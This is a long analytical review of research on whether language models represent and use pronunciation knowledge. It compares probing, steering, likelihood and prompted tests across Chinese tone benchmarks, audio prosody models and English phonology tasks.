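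English has too few words whose article doesn't match their opening sound to show which of the two the direction represents, but French has a suitable set. *Heure* ("hour") and *héros* ("hero") both start with a silent "h" and then a vowel sound, yet French speakers say *l'heure* and *le héros*. A researcher could train a probe on regular words such as *école* ("school"), which begins with a vowel and takes *l'*, and *livre* ("book"), which begins with a consonant and takes *le*. If the probe then grouped *héros* with *école*, the direction would represent the opening sound. If it grouped *héros* with *livre* but *heure* with *école*, the direction would represent the article, because *heure* and *héros* have the same first letter and both begin with a vowel sound.

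## The same knowledge measured in several ways in the same models

Kim and Lee used both an intervention and a question on the same models, but most of the evidence so far comes from different models and words. If GPT-4 fails a prompted syllable test and a probe finds syllable counts in Llama 3, the difference could come from the models, the words or the methods. Ji and colleagues reduce this problem by testing, probing and steering models from one family on the pronunciation of Chinese characters.

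### Why Chinese characters help

A probe for English sounds may be detecting letters instead. Chinese characters have no letters, and a model that receives only token numbers isn't given the components that hint at pronunciation, such as the 包 (bāo) in 胞 (bāo) and 抱 (bào). *Phun-Bench* adds that models often fail to break characters down correctly and that the components are unlikely to reveal the pronunciation. Any help they did give would be greater for consonants and vowels than for tone, since characters that share a component often differ in tone, as 包 and 抱 do.

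Using Chinese doesn't entirely remove the problem of spelling, because dictionaries and textbooks print characters next to their pinyin. A model that has learned from them that 包 goes with "bāo" may represent the letter "b" and the accent mark, and a probe for sounds would also succeed by using that information.

### Statements about pronunciation

PinyinBench, the benchmark Ji and colleagues built, has 38,183 pairs of sentences. In 23,742 of them, each sentence states that two characters have the same initial consonant, final (the rest of the syllable) and tone, but only one sentence is true. The true sentence might pair 摆 (bǎi) with 百 (bǎi), and the false one might pair it with 白 (bái), which differs only in tone. Another 9,441 pairs are about just one of the three properties. The remaining 5,000 use characters with more than one reading.

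The researchers tested 17 models. Fifteen were base versions of Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, meaning they had not been trained to follow instructions. The other two were Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which also processes audio, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is much larger. The table shows the percentage of pairs that some of the models got right; guessing would get 50% right.

| What differs in the false sentence | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | DeepSeek-V4 |
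|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial, final and tone | 56.3 | 76.8 | 78.7 | 88.2 | 98.4 |
| Only the initial | 53.6 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 81.7 | 92.3 |
| Only the final | 53.9 | 66.7 | 69.1 | 80.0 | 90.7 |
| Only the tone | 51.6 | 54.7 | 55.7 | 59.0 | 72.7 |

When only the tone differed, the six Qwen2.5 base models scored between 51.1 and 55.7 per cent, and size made little difference. The models also generally scored lowest on tone when each sentence mentioned only one property, so the difficulty doesn't come only from having to check three properties at once.

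Characters with several readings were harder still. 长, for example, is zhǎng in the word for "grow" but cháng in the Chinese name of the Yangtze. About 95 per cent of the time, the two largest Qwen2.5 models rejected readings that a character never has. But when the false sentence used a reading that the character has in a different word, no model scored above 59 per cent.

### A likelihood test that is also metalinguistic

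Ji and colleagues scored the base models without asking them a question, counting a pair as correct if the true sentence had the higher total log probability. PinyinBench is therefore a likelihood test, but it is also a metalinguistic test because its sentences are statements about pronunciation. This makes low scores as ambiguous as in a prompted test.

Finals can be tested more directly, because Chinese writers often spell the exclamation particle *a* as 呀, 哇 or 哪, depending on the sound before it, much as English writers choose between "a" and "an". Ordinary writing has no obvious equivalent for tone.

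Using the probability of the whole sentence causes another problem. The model predicts the second character before it reaches the claim that the two sound the same, so the character's probability depends little on whether they do and more on how common the character is. Ji and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 17 to 24 percentage points when the frequency of the false pair of characters relative to the true pair increased by one standard deviation. It rose by only 1.6 to 5.5 points when the difference between the sounds increased by one standard deviation.

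Differences in frequency hide some of what the models have learned. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged about 70 per cent over the seven kinds of homophone pair, but reached 77.5 per cent on pairs whose true and false strings were about equally frequent. Scoring only the words after the second character, as 稲垣 and colleagues did for sound symbolism, would remove most of the effect of frequency.

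Ji and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni and DeepSeek-V4 differently from the other models, asking them to choose between two options and scoring the letter they returned. DeepSeek's 17-point lead on tone over the largest Qwen2.5 model could therefore come from its size, its training or the test format. Omni's lead over the base model of the same size could also come from its training or the format.

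The researchers find DeepSeek's score of 72.7 per cent surprising because the task is "extremely easy for humans", but they didn't test any people. They also ran DeepSeek without reasoning. Results from *Phun-Bench* suggest that missing knowledge of tone isn't the main cause of the low score. When the older DeepSeek-V3 was asked to name five characters with exactly the same pronunciation as a given one, 94.9 per cent of the characters it named were correct. It could have memorised lists of homophones from dictionaries, as *Phun-Bench* points out, but such lists contain the information that PinyinBench tests.

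### What the probes recovered

For the probes, Ji and colleagues used 2,300 common characters with a single reading. They put each one at the end of a short prompt, such as "The pronunciation of this character:", and recorded its hidden state at every layer. They reduced each state to 32 numbers and trained linear classifiers to identify the character's initial (22 classes), final (31) and tone (4). They then tested the classifiers on new characters and scored them by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

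In Qwen2.5-7B, tone was easy to decode from the embedding, and its score improved only modestly in later layers. The scores for initials and finals started much lower and rose steeply. The best scores were 0.736 for initials, 0.667 for finals and 0.695 for tone. Ji and colleagues conclude that the models encode tone but struggle to use it in explicit judgments.

But a score of 0.695 means less with four classes than with 22, because guessing does better. The paper reports selectivity for the hidden states in the pronunciation prompt: 0.482 for tone and 0.708 for initials. If these figures belong to the best scores, the classifiers scored about 0.213 for tone and 0.028 for initials on shuffled labels. We can then calculate how much of the distance between chance $F_0$ and a perfect score each probe covered:

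$$\frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

This gives 0.61 for tone and 0.73 for initials. So after allowing for chance, tone at its best layer is harder to decode than initials, and the behavioural scores are in the same order. Tone's advantage at the embedding may also be partly due to its having fewer classes.

Ji and colleagues also give a selectivity of 0.708 for finals. That can't be right if the best score for finals is 0.667, because selectivity is the score minus a control score. If the control score for finals were about 0.03, as it is for initials, the selectivity would be about 0.64.

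### Reading one character and comparing two

Each probe reads a single character, but PinyinBench requires comparing characters. To choose between 百 and 白 as a match for 摆, a model needs the tones of all three. An error in any of them can lead to the wrong choice, so a model that identifies tones fairly well may still score poorly.

Suppose that a reader identifies the class of each character correctly with probability $q$, and that its errors are independent and spread evenly over the other $K-1$ classes. Each wrong class then has probability $e = (1-q)/(K-1)$. The reader assigns two characters to the same class with probability

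$$P_{\text{same}} = q^2 + (K-1)e^2, \qquad P_{\text{different}} = 2qe + (K-2)e^2$$

depending on whether they really belong to the same class or to different ones. It picks the candidate that matches the target, and guesses if both match or neither does. Its expected score is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(P_{\text{same}} - P_{\text{different}}\right) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(q-e)^2$$

Because of the square in the formula, comparison is much harder than identification. The table shows the formula's results for Qwen2.5-7B, with the probe's best score as $q$. These results are approximate because the score is macro-F1, which is not quite the same as accuracy.

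| | Probe's best score | Expected score with perfect comparison, % | Actual score, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.736 | 76 | 67.7 |
| Final | 0.667 | 72 | 66.7 |
| Tone | 0.695 | 68 | 54.7 |

Tone would score lowest even if the model compared characters perfectly. But the tone score is about 13 points below its expected value, compared with about 8 for initials and 5 for finals, so imperfect reading of single characters doesn't explain the whole weakness. The expected scores are probably somewhat too high for all three, for two reasons. The sentences claim that the characters match in every property, so a model could reject a true homophone because it misread the initial. PinyinBench also contains rarer characters that the probes never covered.

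In *Phun-Bench*, Qwen3-8B without reasoning gave the correct pinyin, including the tone, for 99.3 per cent of the most common characters. On the similarity questions where the right answer differed only in one tone, it scored 41 per cent without reasoning and 97 per cent with it. The model could evidently produce most of the pronunciations but needed to write them out before it could compare them.

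### Steering the answer

To test whether the models use these representations, Ji and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the start of an answer, such as "A character with the same initial as 吉, for example", where 吉 is jí. They then changed the hidden state of 吉 to make its initial more like "l". The direction of the change was the average difference between characters such as 吉 (jí) and 梨 (lí), which match in final and tone. As they increased the strength $\alpha$, they measured

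$$a(\alpha) = P_\alpha(\text{target class}) - P_\alpha(\text{source class})$$

where each term is the total probability of the next characters in that class, here those beginning with "l" and those beginning with "j". The highest value averaged 0.52 for initials, 0.40 for finals and 0.16 for tone.

The effect on initials doesn't depend on a memorised list of characters. In six of the changes from one initial to another, 76 to 85 per cent of the target characters that weren't used to construct the direction became more probable.

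The small effect for tone is harder to interpret, because the prompt again asks about pronunciation. If the model can't find a character with the same tone as 吉, changing the tone it represents for 吉 can't have much effect on its answer. When the researchers also stated the tone's number in the prompt, the effect rose to 0.25, so the earlier result was partly due to how the prompt presented the task. The experiment shows that changing the representation of tone has little effect on this kind of answer. It doesn't show whether the model uses tone elsewhere, such as when it continues a pun.

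Decoding a property and changing it also worked best at different places in the model. For initials, steering worked best at the embedding, where the probes did worst. A change there passes through every later layer, so it has more chances to affect the output.

Qwen2.5-Omni had higher probe scores than the base model for all three properties, including tone, but was no easier to steer overall. At layer 8, for example, the effect of steering on initials was 0.41, compared with 0.53 in the base model. Ji and colleagues caution that they examined only the part of Omni that processes text, and that the differences could come from any part of its multimodal training, not just training on speech.

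### Conditions for a fair comparison

If a probe scores 80 per cent and a prompt 60, it is tempting to conclude that the model knows more than it can report. That conclusion requires ruling out several other explanations:

1. **The models differ.** Both methods have to test the same version of a model in the same mode, since turning on reasoning alone can raise a score from 41 to 97 per cent.
2. **The items or the property differ.** A probe for the tone of one character should be compared with a question about the tone of one character. To match PinyinBench's task, the probe would have to take two characters and predict whether their tones agree.
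3. **The chance levels differ.** Subtracting chance and dividing by the remaining distance to a perfect score, as above, puts the two results on a similar scale.
4. **Only the probe has learned from labelled examples.** In five-fold cross-validation, the tone probe trained on about 1,840 characters with their correct tones, while the base models received no examples. The researcher can put examples in the prompt, or read the hidden states with a method that needs no training.
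5. **The question is too hard for other reasons.** If the model still answers badly when the prompt supplies the fact, the test can't show whether it had learned that fact.

Ji and colleagues meet the first condition for Qwen2.5-7B, but they meet the others only partly or not at all. Their comparisons between properties are safer than those between methods. They used the same sentence test for initials, finals and tone, so an unfamiliar sentence format or a lack of examples can't easily explain why results were worst for tone.

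### Grammar by prompt, probability and probe

He, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, applied prompts, string probabilities and probing to the same sentence pairs in the same models. They call the first two methods "psycholinguistic", because these measure behaviour, and probing "neurolinguistic", by analogy with recording brain activity. Hu and Levy instead separated the first two, linking string probabilities with competence and prompts with performance.

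He and colleagues used base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. For a pair such as "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter", they compared the probabilities of the two sentences, asked the model which was better, and trained a logistic regression to separate good sentences from bad ones using the hidden state of the last token. On syntax, the probes averaged 97 per cent, the prompts averaged 56.1 per cent, and the probability comparisons fell in between. They conclude that probing could serve as a "reliable ground truth" for competence.

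The gap is much less impressive given that the probe learns from labelled examples. The English grammar pairs come in 67 sets of 1,000, each built around one pattern, so a probe can learn what marks a bad sentence in those sets. For sentences that leave out repeated words, the probe already succeeded at the embedding layer, so it must have relied on a regularity in the final words, as Liao and Shi's rhyme probes did at that layer.

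He and colleagues correct for such shortcuts by training the same probe on random vectors. If $F$ is the probe's score on the real hidden states and $R$ its score on the random ones, the corrected score is

$$F \times (2 - 2R)$$

$R$ will normally be close to chance (0.5 here) on new items, as with Liao and Shi's random controls, so the correction leaves $F$ unchanged and can't detect regularities in the sentences themselves. Training the probe on some grammatical patterns and testing it on others would be a stricter test.

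He and colleagues also suggest that output probabilities miss knowledge that is clearer in the middle layers. But their 97 per cent comes from the last layer, which the model also uses to compute its probabilities, so information lost before that layer can't explain this gap.

Their comparison of base and chat models is better evidence. Instruction training significantly improved the prompted scores on grammar but barely changed the probes' scores. The probes were trained on labelled examples for both versions, so that advantage can't explain why the prompted scores changed more. Instruction training seems to have made the models better at answering questions about grammar without adding much to what their hidden states encode.

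### Tone of voice in audio models

*Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) reports a similar test of prosody, the pitch, timing and loudness of speech. Prosody can turn a statement into a question without changing a word. The paper tested four models that take recordings as input and answer in text, including the same Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. In the recordings, speakers said the same or nearly the same words as a question and as a statement, or with different emotions.

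The researchers read the hidden states with the logit lens, which applies the model's own final step to an earlier layer and shows whether, say, "question" or "statement" scores higher at that layer. This needs no training on labelled examples, although the researchers did use the labels to pick the best layer. They also trained linear probes to estimate how many bits of information the states contain. The maximum is 1 bit for question or statement and about 2 bits for four equally common emotions.

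For the answers, Peng and Nuchged gave each model the transcript alone, the recording, and the transcript with a written description of the prosody. The transcript alone shows what the model can guess from the words, and the written description shows how well it can answer when it has the relevant fact. They then calculated how much of the difference the recording made up:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{recording} - \text{transcript}}{\text{transcript with description} - \text{transcript}}$$

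In seven of eleven combinations of model and dataset, the late layers favoured the right category, but the answers were worse than when the prompt included a written description. On one set of emotional recordings, the hidden states of Audio Flamingo 3 contained 1.55 of about 2 bits, but its recovery was 43 per cent. In DeSTA2.5-Audio, the probe separated questions from statements perfectly, yet the model answered "statement" for every recording unless the prompt described the prosody. A strong fixed preference for "statement" could completely prevent the information from affecting the model's answers.

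The method's diagnosis varied across the other four combinations. In both emotion datasets, Phi-4's audio component mostly lost the emotions before they reached the language model. Qwen2.5-Omni represented one set of emotions only weakly. On a set of acted emotions, Audio Flamingo 3 recovered 92 per cent of what it would have gained from a written description.

PinyinBench could use the same two reference points. Adding the pinyin to each sentence would show whether a model can judge that bǎi and bái differ in tone when it doesn't have to recall the tones. If DeepSeek-V4 still scored near 73 per cent, its original score would be weak evidence of what it knows about tone.

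*Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap for seven speaking styles, such as whispering and laughing. Probes on the models' audio components identified the style 82 to 85 per cent of the time, while three models answered correctly 20 to 54 per cent of the time, where chance is 14 per cent. Some of this gap comes from the scoring. Qwen2.5-Omni sometimes described sad speech as "sleepy", which was marked wrong although the model had evidently picked up something about the voice. That model also lost some of the information during processing, as probe accuracy fell from about 81 per cent at the input to the language model to 74 per cent at its last layer. Qwen2-Audio is a clearer case of unused information, because probe accuracy stayed near 80 per cent throughout but the model answered correctly only 19.7 per cent of the time.

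Peng and Nuchged also intervened on the hidden states, and every change moved the answers as predicted. In one test, Qwen2.5-Omni labelled 36.6 per cent of the angry recordings as angry. Pushing its hidden states towards the average for angry speech raised this to 100 per cent. But a model that labelled every recording angry would also score 100 per cent, and the researchers acknowledge that strong pushes also changed some correct answers about the other class. The interventions show that the answers depend on this direction, but they don't make the model better at distinguishing angry from neutral speech.

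## How far better prompts and extra training close the gap

If a model has learned how words sound but answers questions about them badly, a better prompt should get many more right answers. The prompt can explain the question or set out the steps, but it must not contain the facts being tested. A large improvement is then good evidence that the model had already learned those facts, but a small one is only weak evidence that it hadn't, since another prompt might have worked.

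### A lesson in the prompt

*P-CoT* applied this idea to the three tasks of PhonologyBench, using twelve models from 2024 or earlier, among them Mistral 7B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompt is a scripted lesson between a teacher and a student. For syllable counting, it has these steps:

1. The researchers tell the model that it is an expert who helps a student count syllables, and define a syllable as a unit of pronunciation with exactly one vowel sound.
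2. The student says that they are ready to learn, and a first sentence follows.
3. The teacher asks the student to find the vowel sounds in each word.
4. The student gives a count for every word and then the correct total, 22.
5. After one, three or five such examples, the model gets the test sentence, with an instruction to add up the vowel sounds and give only the total.

For comparison, the researchers gave the models the same examples without the lesson. The table shows average scores for the twelve models in per cent, calculated from the published results. The fourth column gives the highest score any model reached with any version of the lesson.

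| | Plain question | Three examples | Lesson with three examples | Best with a lesson | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhymes, common words | 53 | 54 | 71 | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| Rhymes, rare words | 31 | 29 | 44 | 62.3 | 60.4 |
| Transcription, frequent words | 37 | 47 | 49 | 82.2 | – |
| Transcription, rarer words | 25 | 32 | 35 | 61.6 | – |
| Syllable counts | 14 | 14 | 27 | 57.4 | 90.0 |

The lesson helped most with rhyme. On common words, Mistral 7B rose from 26.8 to 78.8 per cent with the lesson and its five examples, but only to 27.9 per cent with the examples alone. GPT-4o came within half a point of the human score on common words. On rare words, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-3.5 slightly exceeded the human score, which comes from just two speakers.

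The examples can't explain these gains, since they had almost no effect without the lesson, and the shortest rhyme prompt contains none. That prompt defines rhyming words as words with the same ending sound and asks for exactly five different ones, separated by commas. The eleven models tested with it gained 13 points on average on common words. A definition contains no pronunciations, so the models must already have had whatever made the extra answers correct. Some of the gain may come from tidier lists, though, and some from spelling. The longer lessons offer "explainable" as a rhyme for "available", which is only a near rhyme but has the same last four letters. A model that copied this approach could find many acceptable answers by matching the spelling of word endings.

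In transcription, three examples raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on frequent words from 51.6 to 79.3 per cent, and the lesson added only two more points. A model can learn the answer key's notation from "apparently", "calorie" and "freshman", but not the pronunciation of a thousand other words. The gain is therefore further evidence that the original test marked many correct pronunciations wrong.

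The lesson's effect on syllable counting varied between models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score rose from 21.1 to 57.4 per cent, while GPT-4o scored 20.8 per cent with the plain question and between 19.8 and 22.2 with every version of the lesson. The lesson shows how to count word by word but then asks only for the total, so a model that follows the instruction has to count the whole sentence without writing out any steps. Some models may have written out the counts anyway, as Claude 3 Sonnet did for one sentence in the original benchmark.

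*P-CoT* reports that the lesson improved results consistently across models and tasks, but its tables contain exceptions. Qwen2.5 7B transcribed fewer words correctly with every version, and Ministral 8B's syllable score fell from 15.6 to 10.8 per cent with the one-example lesson. The researchers also tried the model as both teacher and student and reported whichever role worked better for each task, which gave the lesson an advantage over the plain examples. They didn't test the definition, the roles and the dialogue separately. Putting wrong counts into the examples would be a useful check. If scores stayed high, the models would be taking the procedure from the lesson and the pronunciations from their own training.

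### Reasoning before answering

When a model writes out intermediate steps, it gets no new information from outside, so any gain comes from what it had already learned. The cleanest comparison uses one model with reasoning switched on and off. *Phun-Bench* did this with Qwen3-8B on the idioms disguised with characters that sound the same. Without reasoning, the model recovered 15.2 per cent of them. Asked for the two steps separately, it got from the characters to pinyin 95.6 per cent of the time and from pinyin to the idiom 82.6 per cent of the time, which together would give about 79 per cent. With reasoning on, it reached 56.3 per cent. The share of the gap that reasoning closed is therefore

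$$\frac{56.3 - 15.2}{79.0 - 15.2} \approx 0.64$$

So the model had most of the knowledge it needed and could often combine it when it could write out its reasoning. *Phun-Bench* describes the reasoning as building temporary links between words that sound alike. Even Qwen3-Omni-Flash, which can process audio, often transcribed the recordings and then compared the pinyin.

Reasoning can also lower a score through failures unrelated to sound. Qwen3-8B's score on single rhymes fell from 39.9 to 12.6 per cent with reasoning on, because the model tended to repeat sentences or characters endlessly.

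In *Large linguistic models*, Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023) set a harder kind of problem. They later revised the paper to include OpenAI's reasoning model o1. They wrote 30 sets of 40 invented words, each set following a different sound rule, and asked the models which sound changes, what it becomes and where. One such rule turns "b" into "p" at the end of a Turkish word. Three linguistics students marked the answers, and o1 did far better than GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the largest Llama 3.1. Beguš and colleagues suspect that o1's written reasoning made the difference, but they compared different models, so its other training could also explain its lead. Each problem contains all the data needed to solve it, so the results mainly measure how well the models analyse sound patterns, rather than how much English pronunciation they had learned.

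Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step has less predictable effects. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina, 2026) tested eight models on classifying rhymes in Greek poems by the position of the stress and other features. Asking for reasoning raised GPT-4o's score from 7.7 to 50.0 per cent and lowered Llama 3.3 70B's from 23.1 to 7.7. According to the abstract, Claude 4.5 reached its best score of 54 per cent only with step-by-step reasoning, but the results table shows the same score without it. The paper describes a test set of 40 poems, yet every score in that table is a multiple of 1/26. If the scores come from 26 poems, one poem changes a score by almost four points, so only differences as large as GPT-4o's mean much.

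The same researchers had three models write Greek poems with a specified type of rhyme. Without help, the best of them, Claude 3.7, produced a valid poem 3.8 per cent of the time. A rule-based program then checked each rhyme, told the model what was wrong and let it try again, up to 15 times. Claude 3.7's success rate rose to 73.1 per cent. This gain doesn't measure hidden knowledge, because the program supplied the corrections. Even without them, repeated attempts would have helped a lot. If every poem had a 3.8 per cent chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

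$$1 - (1 - 0.038)^{15} \approx 0.44$$

The low starting score also understates the models' ability to rhyme, because the program rejected some good rhymes for matching too closely. In one case, the prompt asked for a plainer type of rhyme, and Claude 3.7 paired two words that also shared the consonant before the stressed vowel.

### Training on transcriptions

To improve the model itself, Liao and Shi trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 general conversations and 1,200 phonology questions (200 on rhyme, 500 on syllables and 500 on transcription). They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In the conversations, they marked at most two words in each question and put the IPA transcriptions of those words at the start of the answer, even when the question had nothing to do with sound. In the phonology answers, the model had to write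 the IPA first and then work from it, for example by counting the vowels or comparing the endings of two words.

Performance improved on all three tasks, though Liao and Shi show the gains in a chart without giving numbers. Accuracy on other tests fell slightly, from 69.9 to 68.8 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 65.3 to 64.4 per cent on a sample of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Repeated runs of the same model varied by about half a point, so the true losses could be smaller or larger.

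The improvement has at least three possible sources. The model may have learned to use pronunciations it already had, learned new ones, or benefited from writing the IPA first. Liao and Shi compared the trained model with models that received a plain question and an instruction about the form of the answer. They didn't report how the untrained Llama 3.1 does when prompted to write the IPA before counting, which would show how much of the gain required training.

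A prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged, so any pronunciation that isn't in the prompt must come from earlier training. Extra training changes the weights, so the better score comes from a model that has seen more examples. Under the published procedure, the training data contain roughly 4,400 transcriptions, most of them in the conversations. A model could learn much from these about how English spelling corresponds to sound and apply it to new words. Liao and Shi say they kept the test words out of training, but they don't describe removing them from the conversations, where a program picked words at random.

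Words with irregular spellings would help to separate the explanations. Suppose the model gets the sounds of "colonel" wrong before the extra training and right after it, although neither "colonel" nor a related word was among the training examples. No spelling rule leads to the "r" sound in the middle, so the model must have had the pronunciation before the extra training. Varying the number of examples would also help. If 20 worked about as well as 1,200, the model probably learned mainly how to answer.

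### Where an instruction takes effect

A prompt can raise a model's score without teaching it anything about sounds if it changes how the model uses information it has already computed about a word. Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, tested this idea on five kinds of yes-or-no judgment: whether a sentence is grammatical, contains a stereotype, is consistent, is plausible, or follows from a story. They gave models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families the instruction before the item, the instruction after it, or four labelled examples with no instruction. At every layer, they trained linear probes to predict the correct judgment, separately from the hidden states of the item and of the output.

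The type of prompt changed the probes' accuracy by at most 0.7 points either way on the item and 2.2 points on the output. These models process text from left to right, so they can't use an instruction that comes after the item while processing the item. Putting the instruction first would let them search the item for the relevant property, but it hardly changed what the probes could recover from the item.

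Information in the output also correlated with the models' accuracy (0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement), while information in the item did not (−0.15). This contrast may be partly circular, because the output is the word "yes" or "no", and a probe reading that word's hidden state can detect the answer the model gave. This probably accounts for some of the correlation, since the probes on the output agreed with the answers most in the early layers, where a hidden state is still close to the word's own embedding.

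Waldis and colleagues then blocked the model's attention to the instruction. When they blocked it for everything that followed, accuracy fell by 58 points, while the probes lost only 0.8 points on the item and 3.0 on the output. But accuracy had been about 66 per cent, so it must have dropped to around 8, far below the 50 per cent expected from random yes-or-no answers. Most of the loss must come from models that no longer answered "yes" or "no" at all, which Waldis and colleagues partly acknowledge. In a more informative intervention, they hid the instruction while the model read the item but left it available for the answer, and accuracy fell by just 4 points.

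None of the five tasks involves sound. If phonology works the same way, the hidden states of "musical" contain about as much information on its syllables whether the task is to count them or to translate the word, and the lesson in *P-CoT* helps the model use that information. Researchers could test this by probing the same words after a plain question and after the lesson. If the answers improved but the probe results did not, the lesson would have changed only how the model uses the information. When Liao and Shi put slashes between letters, the probe results improved but the answers did not reliably improve. Waldis and colleagues' result may not apply to counting syllables, though, because they studied only one-word judgments and counting requires several steps.

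### The case for prompting

Some researchers treat prompting as a second-rate method because of the weaknesses of prompted tests. In the 2025 position paper *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan argue that prompting is behavioural science and belongs beside the study of a model's internal workings. They point out that researchers used prompts to discover that models can learn a task from a few examples and solve more problems when they reason step by step. They think researchers have so far mostly used internal methods to confirm hypotheses they already had. Prompting came first in phonology too, since Liao and Shi modelled their probes on the earlier PhonologyBench.

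Another strong argument for prompted tests is that they work on any model that answers questions. Probes and interventions need hidden states, which companies don't release for closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude. Even probabilities may be unavailable, as Hu and Levy found with ChatGPT and GPT-4. Prompting is therefore the only way outside researchers can test phonology in many of the strongest models. Liao and Shi warn that their findings may not hold for larger proprietary models.

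Prompts also measure what users receive. Good information in a middle layer is no use to someone who asks for a rhyme and gets a wrong answer. Holtzman and Tan argue that a model on its own only produces probabilities, and that one can evaluate it only together with a prompt and a method for choosing tokens. They count a better result from a better prompt as an ability of the whole system. They even see a use in the models' sensitivity to wording. To show what careful prompting can reveal, they cite a study in which models handled ciphers that shift the alphabet by 1, 3 or 13 places much better than ciphers with other shifts. Those three are common on the internet, so the pattern of errors gives a clue about the training data.

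This defence conflicts less with Hu and Levy than it seems to, because Holtzman and Tan define prompting broadly enough to include reading a model's output probabilities. They also concede that internal methods may be better for small models and for questions about units smaller than a token, which include phonemes and many syllables.

Critics reply that answers alone can't show why a model failed. Waldis and colleagues add that the remedy depends on the cause. A model that lacks the information needs more training, while one that has it but doesn't use it may need only a better prompt or more reasoning. Counting every successful prompt as an ability of the whole system doesn't resolve this. For example, Claude 3.7 and the Greek rhyme checker together could write valid poems most of the time, but part of the knowledge was in the checker.

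The problem is worse with closed models, because outsiders know little about the training data and can't check the hidden states. Beguš and colleagues accept that this makes it hard to draw conclusions about a model's internal representations. They recommend writing new problems that can't have been in the training data, repeating each test or using several similar prompts, and publishing every prompt and response in full.
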